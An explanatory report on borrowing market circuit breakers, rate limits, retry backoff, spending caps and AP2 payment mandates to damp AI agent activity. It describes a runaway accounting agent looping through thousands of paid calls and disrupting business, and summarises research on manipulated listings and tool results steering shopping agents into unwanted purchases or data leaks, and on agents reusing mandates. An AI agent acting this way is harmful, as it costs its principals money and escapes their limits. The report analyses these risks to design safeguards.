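# Applying market-style damping to AI agent platforms and protocols

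## What is damping, and what does a market have that AI agents lack?

Damping is any control that slows, caps or pauses automated activity so that a disturbance dies out instead of growing. Stock exchanges damp trading by pausing it for some minutes after a steep fall in prices. Network operators have damped internet routing by ignoring routes that change too often, and companies that sell access to AI models cap the number of requests a customer may send. The same idea now comes up for AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in repeated steps, such as calling tools, sending messages or paying. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, defines an agent as software that plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent that responds to outcomes will also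 respond to outcomes that other agents produce, so a disturbance can grow as it passes between them.

### A price cut and its echoes

Suppose a seller of headphones cuts the price by 5 percent. Several thousand shoppers have each told an agent to buy that model when it gets cheap. Each shopper is a principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The agents detect the cut within seconds and place their orders. Rival sellers' pricing agents detect the lost sales and cut their own prices. Those cuts trigger another group of shopping agents, and the first seller's pricing agent responds to them too.

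Whether the episode stays small depends on the ratio of each round of cuts to the one before. In an invented example with a first cut of 5 points, a ratio of 0.8 gives cuts of 5, 4, 3.2 points and so on, which add up to 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 points. If the ratio is 1.2, the cuts grow, and the fifth alone is more than 10 points. A cap on how far or how often an agent may change a price lowers the ratio. A pause doesn't change the ratio, but it gives somebody time to change the instructions. If nobody does, the cuts resume where they left off.

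Several companies stand between the shopper and the sale. The provider serves the AI model on which the agent runs. A platform is a service on which agents run, meet or trade: here, the marketplace that lists the headphones, or the host that keeps the shopping agent going. Agent protocols are the published standards that join these pieces together:

- MCP (Model Context Protocol), from Anthropic, connects an agent to outside tools and data.
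- A2A (Agent2Agent), from Google, lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks.
- AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), also from Google, carries a principal's signed authorisation for a payment.

The example has no venue, a single place through which all activity of one kind passes and whose operator can stop it. The headphones are sold on several marketplaces and on the sellers' own sites, the agents run on several providers' models, and no single company handles all the traffic.

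On 2 December 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers paying $20 a month access to its Dots agents, which can make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the competing Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

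Businesses have moved more cautiously. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations connect agents to one another on purpose, and that customer-facing agents mostly have narrow jobs and strict limits. Consumers' own agents, however, were starting to use these organisations' services. A selection of interviews is weak evidence about the whole economy, but it suggests that buying agents like the one in the headphone example are arriving before their selling counterparts.

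### The proposal to borrow from markets

The case for market-style controls on agents relies heavily on the crash of 6 May 2010. An automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, set off other trading programs, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent in roughly ten minutes. It had recovered most of the loss by about 3 p.m. According to IT Brew's account of the regulator's findings, exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent above or below their earlier value.

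*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, treats this "flash crash" as a warning about economies of AI agents, which also act faster than people can follow. It proposes automated overseers that would immediately freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, then pass the hard cases to human reviewers. A companion paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls for "circuit breakers", the financial term for rules that trigger a halt, with responses ranging from local slowdowns to a pause of the whole system.

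So far, only an analogy supports the claim that controls which work on shares would also work on agents. Neither paper reports an actual crash among commercial agents. Both compare agents to markets on speed and feedback, which is fair, but the analogy is weaker on institutions. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive quoted by IT Brew, imagined retailers' agents all ordering twelve months of stock from China and searching a marketplace of vendors for the best price. He observed that such marketplaces have no mechanism for a circuit breaker.

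### The working parts of a halt

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and revised them in 2012. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the present rules. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent rule applies.

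The rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. A New York Stock Exchange filing published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2021) gives the times for 9 March to the second. The exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index's fall reached the 7 percent threshold at 9:34:13. Automatic messages then stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and the options exchanges, whose rules tie them to the stock market, also stopped. The reopening auctions began at 9:49:13.

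This mechanism has six parts: a measured quantity (the index), a threshold, someone able to stop all trading, a common clock, legal authority, and a procedure for reopening. These parts must work well together, as delays at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange show. The exchange, where futures on the same index trade, did not take the stock exchanges' data feed, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. That took about a minute each time. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays, and those trades stood, whereas the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades of their own.

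The exchange concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, since price quotes became steadier after each reopening. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion, because nobody can observe the same days without halts, and the working group behind the analysis consisted of the exchanges, their fellow self-regulator and industry advisers. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts clearly gave people fifteen minutes to think, but it is hard to say how much else they did.

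Single securities have a finer control, limit up-limit down, which the exchanges designed after the 2010 crash. Two data processors take the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes and publish a band around it:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage is 5 for most large-company shares above $3 and 10 for most smaller ones, so a large company's share with a reference price of $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer falls to the lower edge or the best bid rises to the upper one, the market has 15 seconds to move away. If it does not, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which covers every exchange under the LULD Plan. The 15 seconds are meant to let a momentary spike pass. This does not always work, and the pauses of 24 August 2015 became the standard example of the mechanism misfiring.

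Exchanges have just had to decide whether this design suits a thinner market. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that they start trading overnight on the evening of 6 December 2026, in hours that accounted for 0.8 percent of all trading in the spring quarter. For these hours, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves bands of 20 percent and no automatic pause. The listing exchange may still halt a share at its discretion, but the share then stays halted for the rest of the night. Trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are present, because a pause's usefulness depends on how many return after it.

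Brokers apply the remaining control before an order reaches an exchange. Under the market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker must reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, along with orders that look mistaken in price or size or seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive certifies them every year. The rule is also meant to protect other market participants and "the stability of the financial system", an aim quoted in *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The rule still has its own chapter in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

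### Which of the parts do agents have?

The answer depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents, as when a retailer's stock and pricing agents talk to each other. Under federated governance, several organisations accept an agreed set of rules, such as those of a marketplace. Open environments have no common authority, only standards that participants may choose to adopt. The headphone example starts in the federated tier and moves into the open one as soon as a shopper's agent compares prices across sites.

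A market index is a measured quantity with no obvious counterpart among AI agents, since bursts of messages, tool calls and purchases have no common unit. A single organisation can log everything its agents do, and a marketplace can count the orders it receives, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) notes that perhaps no party can observe the global state of an agent economy.

Judging whether a threshold is a good one takes records, which the exchanges have. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* reviewed a year of trading and found no reason to recalibrate the price bands. An organisation could do the same with its own logs, but there is no shared record of what an ordinary day looks like for agents operating in the open.

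*Someone able to stop everything.* The stock market does not quite have a single off switch, but its exchanges behave as one venue because they have to. Seventeen exchanges, many of them competitors, were party to the latest amendment of the limit up-limit down plan, together with FINRA. When the Texas Stock Exchange was preparing to open, the SEC dealt with an amendment to bring it into the plan as well. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the US stock market is a federation with a statute behind it. AI agents have no single off switch either. A marketplace for headphones can stop its own sales, but the shopper's agent can carry on at the next shop. A provider can cut off the agents that run on its models, but agents on another provider's models keep running.

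*A common clock* is the part agents could adopt most easily, since computers already agree on the time to well within a second. But agents lack a shared signal to go with it. The Chicago exchange had a clock in March 2020 and was still a minute late, because the message came by telephone.

*Legal authority.* The exchanges' plan rests on the Securities Exchange Act, and their rules let them cancel certain completed trades. A company can switch off its own agents without a statute. In a federation, authority comes from a contract and covers only those who signed it. In the open tier, no one has authority over a stranger's agent.

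An exchange can reopen after a halt by collecting orders during the halt and matching them in an auction at a single price. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A marketplace for AI agents could perhaps do the same for purchases, but messages and tool calls have no price at which to clear the queue. If thousands of agents retry the moment a pause ends, the restart may cause another disturbance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) calls for safe procedures for resuming but leaves their design open.

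The same paper assumes most of the other missing parts. Its agents trade in a controlled environment apart from the open internet. Each has an identity in a central directory that ties it to a verified legal owner, and authorised overseers can interrupt any of them. Under these assumptions, a halt looks feasible. But *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that, unless something changes, the agent economy will emerge by accident and with few barriers between it and the human economy, because no single actor controls how separate the two are. If the authors' forecast is right, the setting their halts need won't exist by default.

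That makes the brokers' checks the more promising ones to adopt for the open tier. A broker needs only a position between the customer and the exchange and a limit set in advance. It doesn't need to see the whole market or have power over anyone else's customers. Model providers are already in a similar position, because every step an agent takes on a hosted model begins with a request to the company that serves the model.

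## What do providers' rate limits control?

Providers already control those requests with rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. Tokens are the fragments of text, roughly four characters each, that a model reads and writes. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts a single coding-agent session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, spread over dozens of requests.

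### How a token bucket works

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, in its developer documentation, says the company uses the token bucket method to enforce its limits. The "tokens" in this older term are permits to send a request, not units of text, so "permit" is clearer here.

The bucket holds up to B permits and gains new ones at a steady rate of r per second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the provider refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

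Take a bucket that holds 10 permits and gains one per second. A shopping service that has been idle sends 25 requests at once. Ten go through, the provider refuses 15, and the bucket is empty. From then on, the service can send one request a second, using each permit as it arrives. If it slows down to one request every two seconds, the bucket gains half a permit a second and is full again after 20 seconds. Over any stretch of T seconds:

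requests admitted ≤ B + r × T

This comes to 70 requests in a minute and 3,610 in an hour, so the burst matters less over longer periods. The arithmetic is the same for a limit on text, except that longer requests use more permits.

### What the providers count

OpenAI and Google publish similar rules for their own models.

| Provider | What counts | Period | Whose use counts together | What a refused client receives |
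|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens | Minute | The organisation, which can set lower limits for its workspaces | Error 429, naming the limit, often with a number of seconds to wait |
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens | Minute or day | The organisation and the project | Error 429, sometimes with a number of seconds to wait |
| Google (Gemini API) | Requests and input tokens | Minute; for requests, also the day | The project | Error 429, "RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED" |

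The limits are high. Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute to 13,000 requests and 10 million input tokens a minute. Cached input doesn't count toward the token limit, so a customer with 80 percent of its input cached can process 10 million input tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

Error 429 is the web's standard code for "too many requests", but a customer who receives it from Google Cloud's pay-as-you-go service may not have exceeded any quota. There, the error means that customers are competing for shared capacity. The retry time given with the error can also be misleading. In *429 errors despite waiting after retryDelay*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an error message suggested trying again in one second, although the project had used up its quota for the day. An agent that followed this advice would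 keep failing until the quota reset at midnight Pacific time.

### What happens when 1,000 clients try again

Most software retries a request that a server refuses. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because each one uses more of the server's time to improve one client's chances. The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its wait before each retry, for example from one second to two, then four. Engineers add a random delay, known as jitter, to keep clients from retrying at the same time.

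Suppose a server admits 100 requests a second, its bucket holds 100 permits, and it has just refused 1,000 clients. No new clients arrive. The outcome depends on how the 1,000 retry:

| Retry schedule | Requests sent | Time until the last client gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every second, all together | 5,500 | 10 seconds |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8... seconds, all together | 5,500 | 1,023 seconds |
| Spread over windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds | 2,900 | Under 15 seconds |

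On the first schedule, 1,000 requests arrive after one second and 100 succeed, then 900 arrive, and so on down to 100. The second schedule sends the same batches at growing intervals, so the tenth and last arrives after 17 minutes, and most permits overflow while no requests are arriving. On the third, 100 clients succeed in the first window, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, and the remaining 300 fit easily into the fourth.

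The first schedule, with its immediate retries, finishes soonest only because this server does no work to refuse a request. Real servers do some. If refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of serving it, then refusing 1,000 uses up the server's whole capacity for that second. Nobody gets through, and the same 1,000 clients try again a second later. With the spread-out schedule, everyone still gets through within 15 seconds.

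Engineers call the stuck state a retry storm. It is an example of what *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls a metastable failure, one that outlasts its cause. Such failures are rare but often occur in widely reported cloud outages. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a collection of 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them.

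Retries can make a small overload grow. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The 100 that fail come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry. The Amazon article describes a request that passes through five layers with three tries at each, which can raise the load on a failing database to 3⁵ = 243 times normal. Agents have such layers too. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the company's client library retries twice by default, which makes three attempts. If the program that runs the agent also makes three, a single request can become nine.

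Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff helps with short spikes, but helps with long overloads only if it reduces the total work. It does so when each client finishes one request before starting the next, but not when many clients arrive independently, because newcomers don't know that others are holding back. An agent working through a task step by step fits the first case, while thousands of shoppers' agents reacting to the same price cut are closer to the second.

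Giving up can also waste the tokens an agent has already used. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents on one Anthropic account, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In their simulations with ten or more agents, 72 to 100 percent failed without coordination. Those agents quit at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the figures probably overstate the risk for software that retries sensibly.

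When the failed request is an action, a retry may repeat it. If an order for headphones times out, the agent can't tell whether the shop received it. Shops can guard against duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that marks a second request as a copy of the first, but the agent must send the same key again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on simulated software tasks. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the test labelled a second, useless key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no such mistakes, but an agent's retry behaviour can still depend on wording that no rate limit takes into account.

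### Why agents can provoke each other within the limits

The three providers give similar reasons for their limits: to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep the service running. Counting requests and tokens per customer is enough for these purposes. To recognise a feedback loop, a provider would need to know what triggered each request, which the counts don't show.

The headphone price cuts would stay well within these limits. If a pricing agent needs two requests to decide on a cut, five rounds of cuts take ten requests, and Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute. The rival seller's agent draws on a different bucket, perhaps at a different provider, and its use looks just as ordinary. A company that hosts thousands of shoppers' agents under one account, however, has one bucket for all of them. If a sudden rush for one product empties it, agents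 shopping for other things are refused too.

A request count also leaves out what happens after the model answers. An agent may then ask 20 shops for a quote, and each shop's agent may check with five suppliers. The first agent's provider counts only one request, although it led to 120 others elsewhere.

In *AEGIS*, IBM researchers Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) measured how much damage single calls can do. They reviewed 937 tools that agents can reach through MCP and judged that 441 have settings, such as the number of records to fetch, that could cause excessive use of resources. They then had 200 simultaneous users each make one call to an image server, asking for 1,000 images, and 196 of the calls failed. A limit of one request per user would have allowed all 200 calls.

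AEGIS, the researchers' remedy, checks the settings of each call before it reaches the tool. They set a cap of 10 images based on load tests, and with the cap in force they recorded 200 successes and no failures. This result is hard to interpret because AEGIS rejects calls above the cap and all 200 were far above it, so the successes may include quick refusals. The unprotected half of the test is more informative, although it involved only one purpose-built server running on a laptop.

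The evidence is thinner for work that spreads across several tools. Priya and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Errico, Ngiam and Sojan as showing that rate limiting alone is insufficient for such work, but their own experiment doesn't test work across several tools. They also cite two 2026 papers in which malicious tool descriptions or circular sets of tools drive up an agent's token use while its answers still look correct. A token limit would slow this growth because the extra work passes through the model, but it wouldn't stop a short instruction from starting a large job on someone else's server.

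### Where refused requests go

A refusal slows an agent only if the agent waits. Many developers connect to models through a gateway, software that can pass a failed request to another provider. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) names LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter as examples, and LiteLLM covers more than 100 providers. If two providers each allow 4,000 requests a minute, an agent with a gateway can send 8,000, and neither provider sees the total. Extra accounts at a single provider could have a similar effect.

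A fallback provider may not be able to handle the traffic diverted to it. Google's chapter on cascading failures describes two groups of servers, one of which fails. The other group's load rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests a second, which is more than it can handle, so its servers begin to crash and it ends up completing far fewer than 1,000. Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway company Metriqual, produced a retry storm in a test with 100 simultaneous conversations. Retries at fixed intervals locked the gateway out of a fallback provider with a strict rate limit until the researchers switched to exponential backoff with jitter. Under OpenAI's rules, failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so repeated retries can prolong a lockout. The Metriqual test is only weak evidence about what would happen between two large providers, whose limits are much higher.

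Backoff would ease these storms, but it depends on clients cooperating. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says every client should use it "to dampen error amplification", and that fixing the behaviour of millions of mobile apps can take weeks. Consumers' agents could be as slow to fix if their retry rules are in software on people's phones.

### A ceiling on speed

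Unlike a market halt, a rate limit works without anyone having to recognise a disturbance. A token bucket that holds B requests and refills at r requests per second admits at most B + r × T requests in T seconds, whether they come from a bug, an attack or two agents triggering each other. If an agent's requests to a provider double every minute, the doubling ends at the limit, and the total number admitted can then grow only linearly.

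How much this helps depends on how low the limit is. An agent that needs 20 requests for each purchase can make 200 purchases a minute under a limit of 4,000 requests a minute, but only two under a limit of 40. Providers have little reason to set the lower limit for a customer in good standing, and OpenAI and Google raise limits automatically as customers spend more. But customers can set a low limit themselves. A retailer could put its pricing agents in a separate Anthropic workspace with a low rate limit, in addition to any cap on their spending.

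OpenAI may also refuse traffic that rises too quickly, with an error called "slow_down", even if the customer is within its limits. As a rule of thumb, customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes almost an hour and a half. This rule acts on the ratio of each round to the last, which determines whether the headphone price cuts die out. But it applies only to one customer's traffic at one provider, and a price war that needs only a few requests per round would never trigger it.

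## Can spending caps and payment mandates contain an agent?

A spending cap limits how much money an agent or account may spend in a given period. It can stop a stream of expensive requests that arrive at an ordinary pace, which rate limits tend to miss.

Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent at a global financial-services company that produced such a stream. While reconciling anomalies in a ledger, the agent came across a corrupted null value. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record itself. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, gives the account second-hand, crediting the facts to *AI risk and resilience* (2026),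 a report by Google's security company Mandiant, by way of Pogorelec's article *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

Averaged over a full hour, the loop made 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or $833 a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit for Claude Opus 5.5 would have allowed 16 times as many calls a minute.

### Alerts and hard limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two separate controls. A spend alert sends a notification when the month's costs reach a chosen amount, but requests continue. A hard limit makes further requests fail until somebody raises it or the next month begins. To set a hard limit, the customer must enter a monthly amount and also switch on enforcement. The limit can apply to a whole organisation or to one project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a monthly hard limit for a single API key,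 the credential a program uses to identify itself.

Anthropic sets a hard monthly cap for every customer on its standard tiers, and customers can set a lower one for the organisation or for a workspace. If the accounting agent's $833 a minute had all gone to Anthropic, the standard caps would have stopped it at very different points:

| Anthropic tier | Monthly cap | Time for the loop to reach it |
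|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 36 seconds |
| Build | $1,000 | 72 seconds |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4 hours |
| Custom | None | Never |

The default cap protects small customers well. A large company on the Scale tier would have paid the whole $50,000 without reaching its cap, so it needs its own lower cap.

An alert depends on how quickly somebody reads it. If the company had set one at $500 and an engineer had stopped the agent 20 minutes after it arrived, the loop would have cost about $17,000. Even a hard limit can take effect late. OpenAI warns that its systems may process a little extra usage before the limit takes hold. In general:

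loss ≤ cap + spending rate × delay

With a cap of $1,000 and a delay of one minute, the loop could have cost $1,833. The delay matters far more on cloud platforms, where an agent may also rent computers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's activity log records a new machine or a model call within minutes, but that the cost takes a day to appear in the billing data. A loop that spent $833 a minute for 24 hours would cost $1.2 million before the first figures arrived. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on the actions themselves. It also recommends narrower permissions, such as a rule that bars agent-operated accounts from starting expensive types of machine. It traces one $14,000 incident to long-lived access keys stored on a server, and another to a single credential with unrestricted rights to start machines.

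### When the cap is reached

A monthly cap can also stop useful work for a long time. After a customer reaches Anthropic's standard cap, its requests fail until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it gets a higher limit sooner. A loop that exhausts the cap on the 3rd could shut down every agent in the organisation for four weeks, whereas most market-wide trading halts last 15 minutes. The risk of a long shutdown gives customers a reason to set their caps well above normal spending, which raises the possible loss.

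The agent's software also has to recognise that it has hit a spending cap. Anthropic returns error 429 for its standard cap, the same code as for a rate limit, but without a number of seconds to wait. Software that handles both the same way and retries every second would send more than two million useless requests in those four weeks. A separate detail in the error identifies the spending cap, but the developer has to write a check for it. For a limit that the customer has set, Anthropic normally returns a different code, 400.

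A spending limit on a customer's default workspace may fail to count or stop some of the usage there, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The organisation's own limit covers those sessions.

Churchill's remedy is a budget for each task, which the software checks before every paid action. If the next call would exceed the budget, the agent stops and a person takes over. This suits a runaway loop better than a monthly limit does, because a task's normal cost is easier to predict and stopping one task leaves the others running. However, the cost of a model's answer isn't known until the answer is complete. The software can reserve the most that a call could cost, then release whatever the call didn't use. An agent that has spent $17 of a $20 budget would have to stop before a call that might cost $4, even if the call would probably have cost $2.

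Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. That would have ended the accounting agent's loop at the first failed call, but it relies on the agent to judge when it is stuck. A budget enforced by separate software works even when the agent judges wrongly.

### A purchase with nobody watching

Provider caps limit the cost of running a model, but an agent that shops also spends its principal's money at merchants. AP2, Google's payment protocol, restricts that spending with mandates, which are signed authorisations that specify what an agent may buy or pay, and within what limits. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added support for purchases that the agent completes after the user has left.

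AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among several roles. For the headphones, a purchase would go like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts an open mandate, which describes acceptable purchases without naming a final one: these headphones, from this shop, for at most $200. One part covers the goods and another the payment.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen whose software may not use a language model, shows the draft to the user and obtains a signature. The signed mandate contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.
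3. The user leaves. When the price falls, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for this one purchase. It contains a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered the price or the goods.
5. The credential provider, for example the company behind a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the payment is within the limits, it releases a payment credential.
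6. The shop compares the closed mandate for the goods with the open one and with its own checkout. Its payment processor then confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout, and takes the payment.

In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199.

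The comparisons in steps 5 and 6 must run in deterministic code, even if the shop or the credential provider otherwise uses AI agents. That makes a mandate much stronger than an instruction in an agent's prompt. An agent told to spend no more than $200 may misunderstand the instruction or be talked out of it, but a correct verifier will still refuse a payment of $201.

These checks resemble the ones US brokers apply to orders. But a broker must keep control of its own checks, while AP2 lets every role delegate its responsibilities.

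### Who keeps the running total?

A verifier can check some of AP2's limits using only the mandates it is given, but others depend on what the agent has bought before.

| Constraint | What the verifier checks | Needs earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | This payment is between a minimum and a maximum | No |
| Allowed payees | The merchant is on a list | No |
| Execution date | The payment falls within a set period | No |
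| Budget | All payments together stay within a total | Yes |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within a maximum | Yes |

The budget rule is simple arithmetic:

this payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget

Suppose a shopper signs a mandate with a budget of $1,000, and the agent spends $400 and then $350. A third payment of $250 would use up the budget exactly. A payment of $300 would bring the total to $1,050, so the verifier must refuse it. Someone must add each approved payment to the total.

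AP2 requires this record but doesn't specify who keeps it. The credential provider, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor all verify payment mandates, and each may see only part of the agent's spending. If the mandate allows two cards from different credential providers, the agent could pay $600 with each. Each provider would see a $600 payment within the $1,000 budget, but the total would be $1,200. With k separate tallies, the agent could spend up to k times the budget.

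The credential provider seems best placed to keep the running total, because it sees every purchase made with its card or account at any shop. A principal can make sure that total covers all the agent's spending by allowing only one payment instrument in the mandate. This is less convenient, and the provider must still update the total before approving another payment. If it checks two $600 payments against the old total at the same moment, it will approve both, even if only one fits under the cap.

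The budget's unit is another possible source of error. AP2 states payment amounts in cents, but its example budget reads "1000.00" and the definition doesn't specify dollars or cents. If an agent's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and a verifier reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too high. Developers can settle this among themselves, but the cap works only if both sides use the same unit.

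The recurrence constraint also does little to slow an agent down. Its frequencies run from daily to annual, plus "on demand", which sets no minimum interval. A principal who wants to let an agent buy twice in one day has to choose "on demand", and the agent could then spend the whole budget within a minute. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, so someone could add a limit on purchases per hour. That constraint would also need a record of earlier payments.

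### A rule that the agent must apply to itself

AP2 also has a rule against using one mandate for several purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must wait for a rejection before presenting another, for example to a different shop.

This would usefully damp activity. If each attempt takes ten seconds, an agent can make at most six attempts a minute under one mandate, however active the market is. It also puts the agent in the situation where backoff works best.

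But the rule binds the shopping agent, the party the mandates are supposed to constrain, and AP2 itself treats an agent as a potential attacker. If the agent shows the same open mandate to two shops at once, with a different closed mandate for each, neither shop can tell from its own documents that the other is involved. A credential provider that serves both purchases could notice, which is another reason to give it the running total.

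An agent that obeys the rule can also run into difficulty. If a shop's reply gets lost, the agent has no rejection and may not try elsewhere, so it has to wait for the reply or ask the user for a new mandate. The rule also causes trouble for recurring payments, because an agent that pays a monthly bill must present the mandate again after a success, which produces no rejection. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by allowing reuse only where the recurrence and budget constraints permit it and every cumulative limit still holds. It makes the verifiers responsible for enforcing this, which seems right, and also requires them to reject any closed mandate they have already accepted.

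Delegation makes it even harder to keep total spending within a limit. A shopping agent might hand the search for a flight to a specialist agent, along with $400 of a $1,000 travel budget. The open mandate is tied to the first agent's key, so the specialist can't sign purchases under it. AP2's designers consider delegation possible in principle, but the current specification doesn't cover it. For now, the specialist can look for flights while the first agent signs, or the user can sign a second mandate. A second mandate for $400 raises the total authorized spending to $1,400 unless the user also replaces the first with one for $600.

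### What security researchers found in 2026

Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. They scored each threat across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight as high in at least one. They built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences.

Their main finding is that mandates don't protect a shopping agent from manipulation before signing. Mandates protect the details of a transaction from later changes, but the agent bases those details on product listings, tool results and messages from other agents, none of which the signatures cover. Someone who manipulates this material can lead the agent to sign a valid mandate for a purchase its principal wouldn't want, even if every verifier works correctly.

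A spending limit still helps when an agent is deceived. If the agent falls for a misleading listing under a mandate for one payment of at most $200, the principal loses at most $200. The mandate's narrowness matters more than how the agent was deceived, and a list of allowed merchants can prevent many bad purchases.

Attacks that reuse a mandate are a more serious problem for a cap because they add payments the principal never allowed for. Aviv and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found flaws in version 0.1 that let someone reuse a mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without detection. Version 0.2 added defences against this. Aviv and colleagues also cite Debi and colleagues, who showed that malicious content could manipulate an AP2-style agent's product rankings and leak user data despite signed mandates. Such a leak costs the principal no money at the time, so it would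 not count against any budget.

Other researchers have compared AP2 with its rivals. According to Aviv and colleagues, Mao and colleagues found recurring types of attack across seven protocols for agent commerce, and Hu and Rong found that no protocol fully ensures both the integrity of a payment's authorisation and accountability for its settlement. AP2's difficulties with mandates therefore don't seem unique to its design.

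This evidence shows what can go wrong, but gives little indication of how often it will. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they had to build their own test system. For the same reason, nobody has shown that AP2's budgets hold up under heavy commercial use. The count of 48 threats also depends on how finely the researchers divide them.

### Cards and stablecoins

The bank that issued a payment card already keeps a running total. It checks each shop's approval request against the remaining credit or balance. It can decline a payment in seconds, block the card or, in many cases, reverse a disputed charge later. If a shopper gives an agent a separate card with a $200 limit, the bank enforces that limit across all shops. The bank usually knows the merchant and the amount but not the exact goods, so it can't tell whether the agent bought the right headphones. AP2's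 mandate for the goods addresses that gap.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets agents pay for web services with stablecoins. These are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A server responds to a request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a transfer for that amount, and the server provides the service once it has verified the payment. This suits very small purchases, such as a single piece of data for a fraction of a cent.

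A wallet signature may permit far more than a mandate does. AP2 works with any kind of payment instrument, so a user could sign a mandate for $200 and give the agent access to a wallet that holds $5,000. The blockchain checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money, but it doesn't check the mandate unless someone has built that check into the wallet. An agent that can sign freely could therefore transfer all $5,000. Some signatures grant an allowance, which lets another party withdraw tokens later, sometimes without limit.

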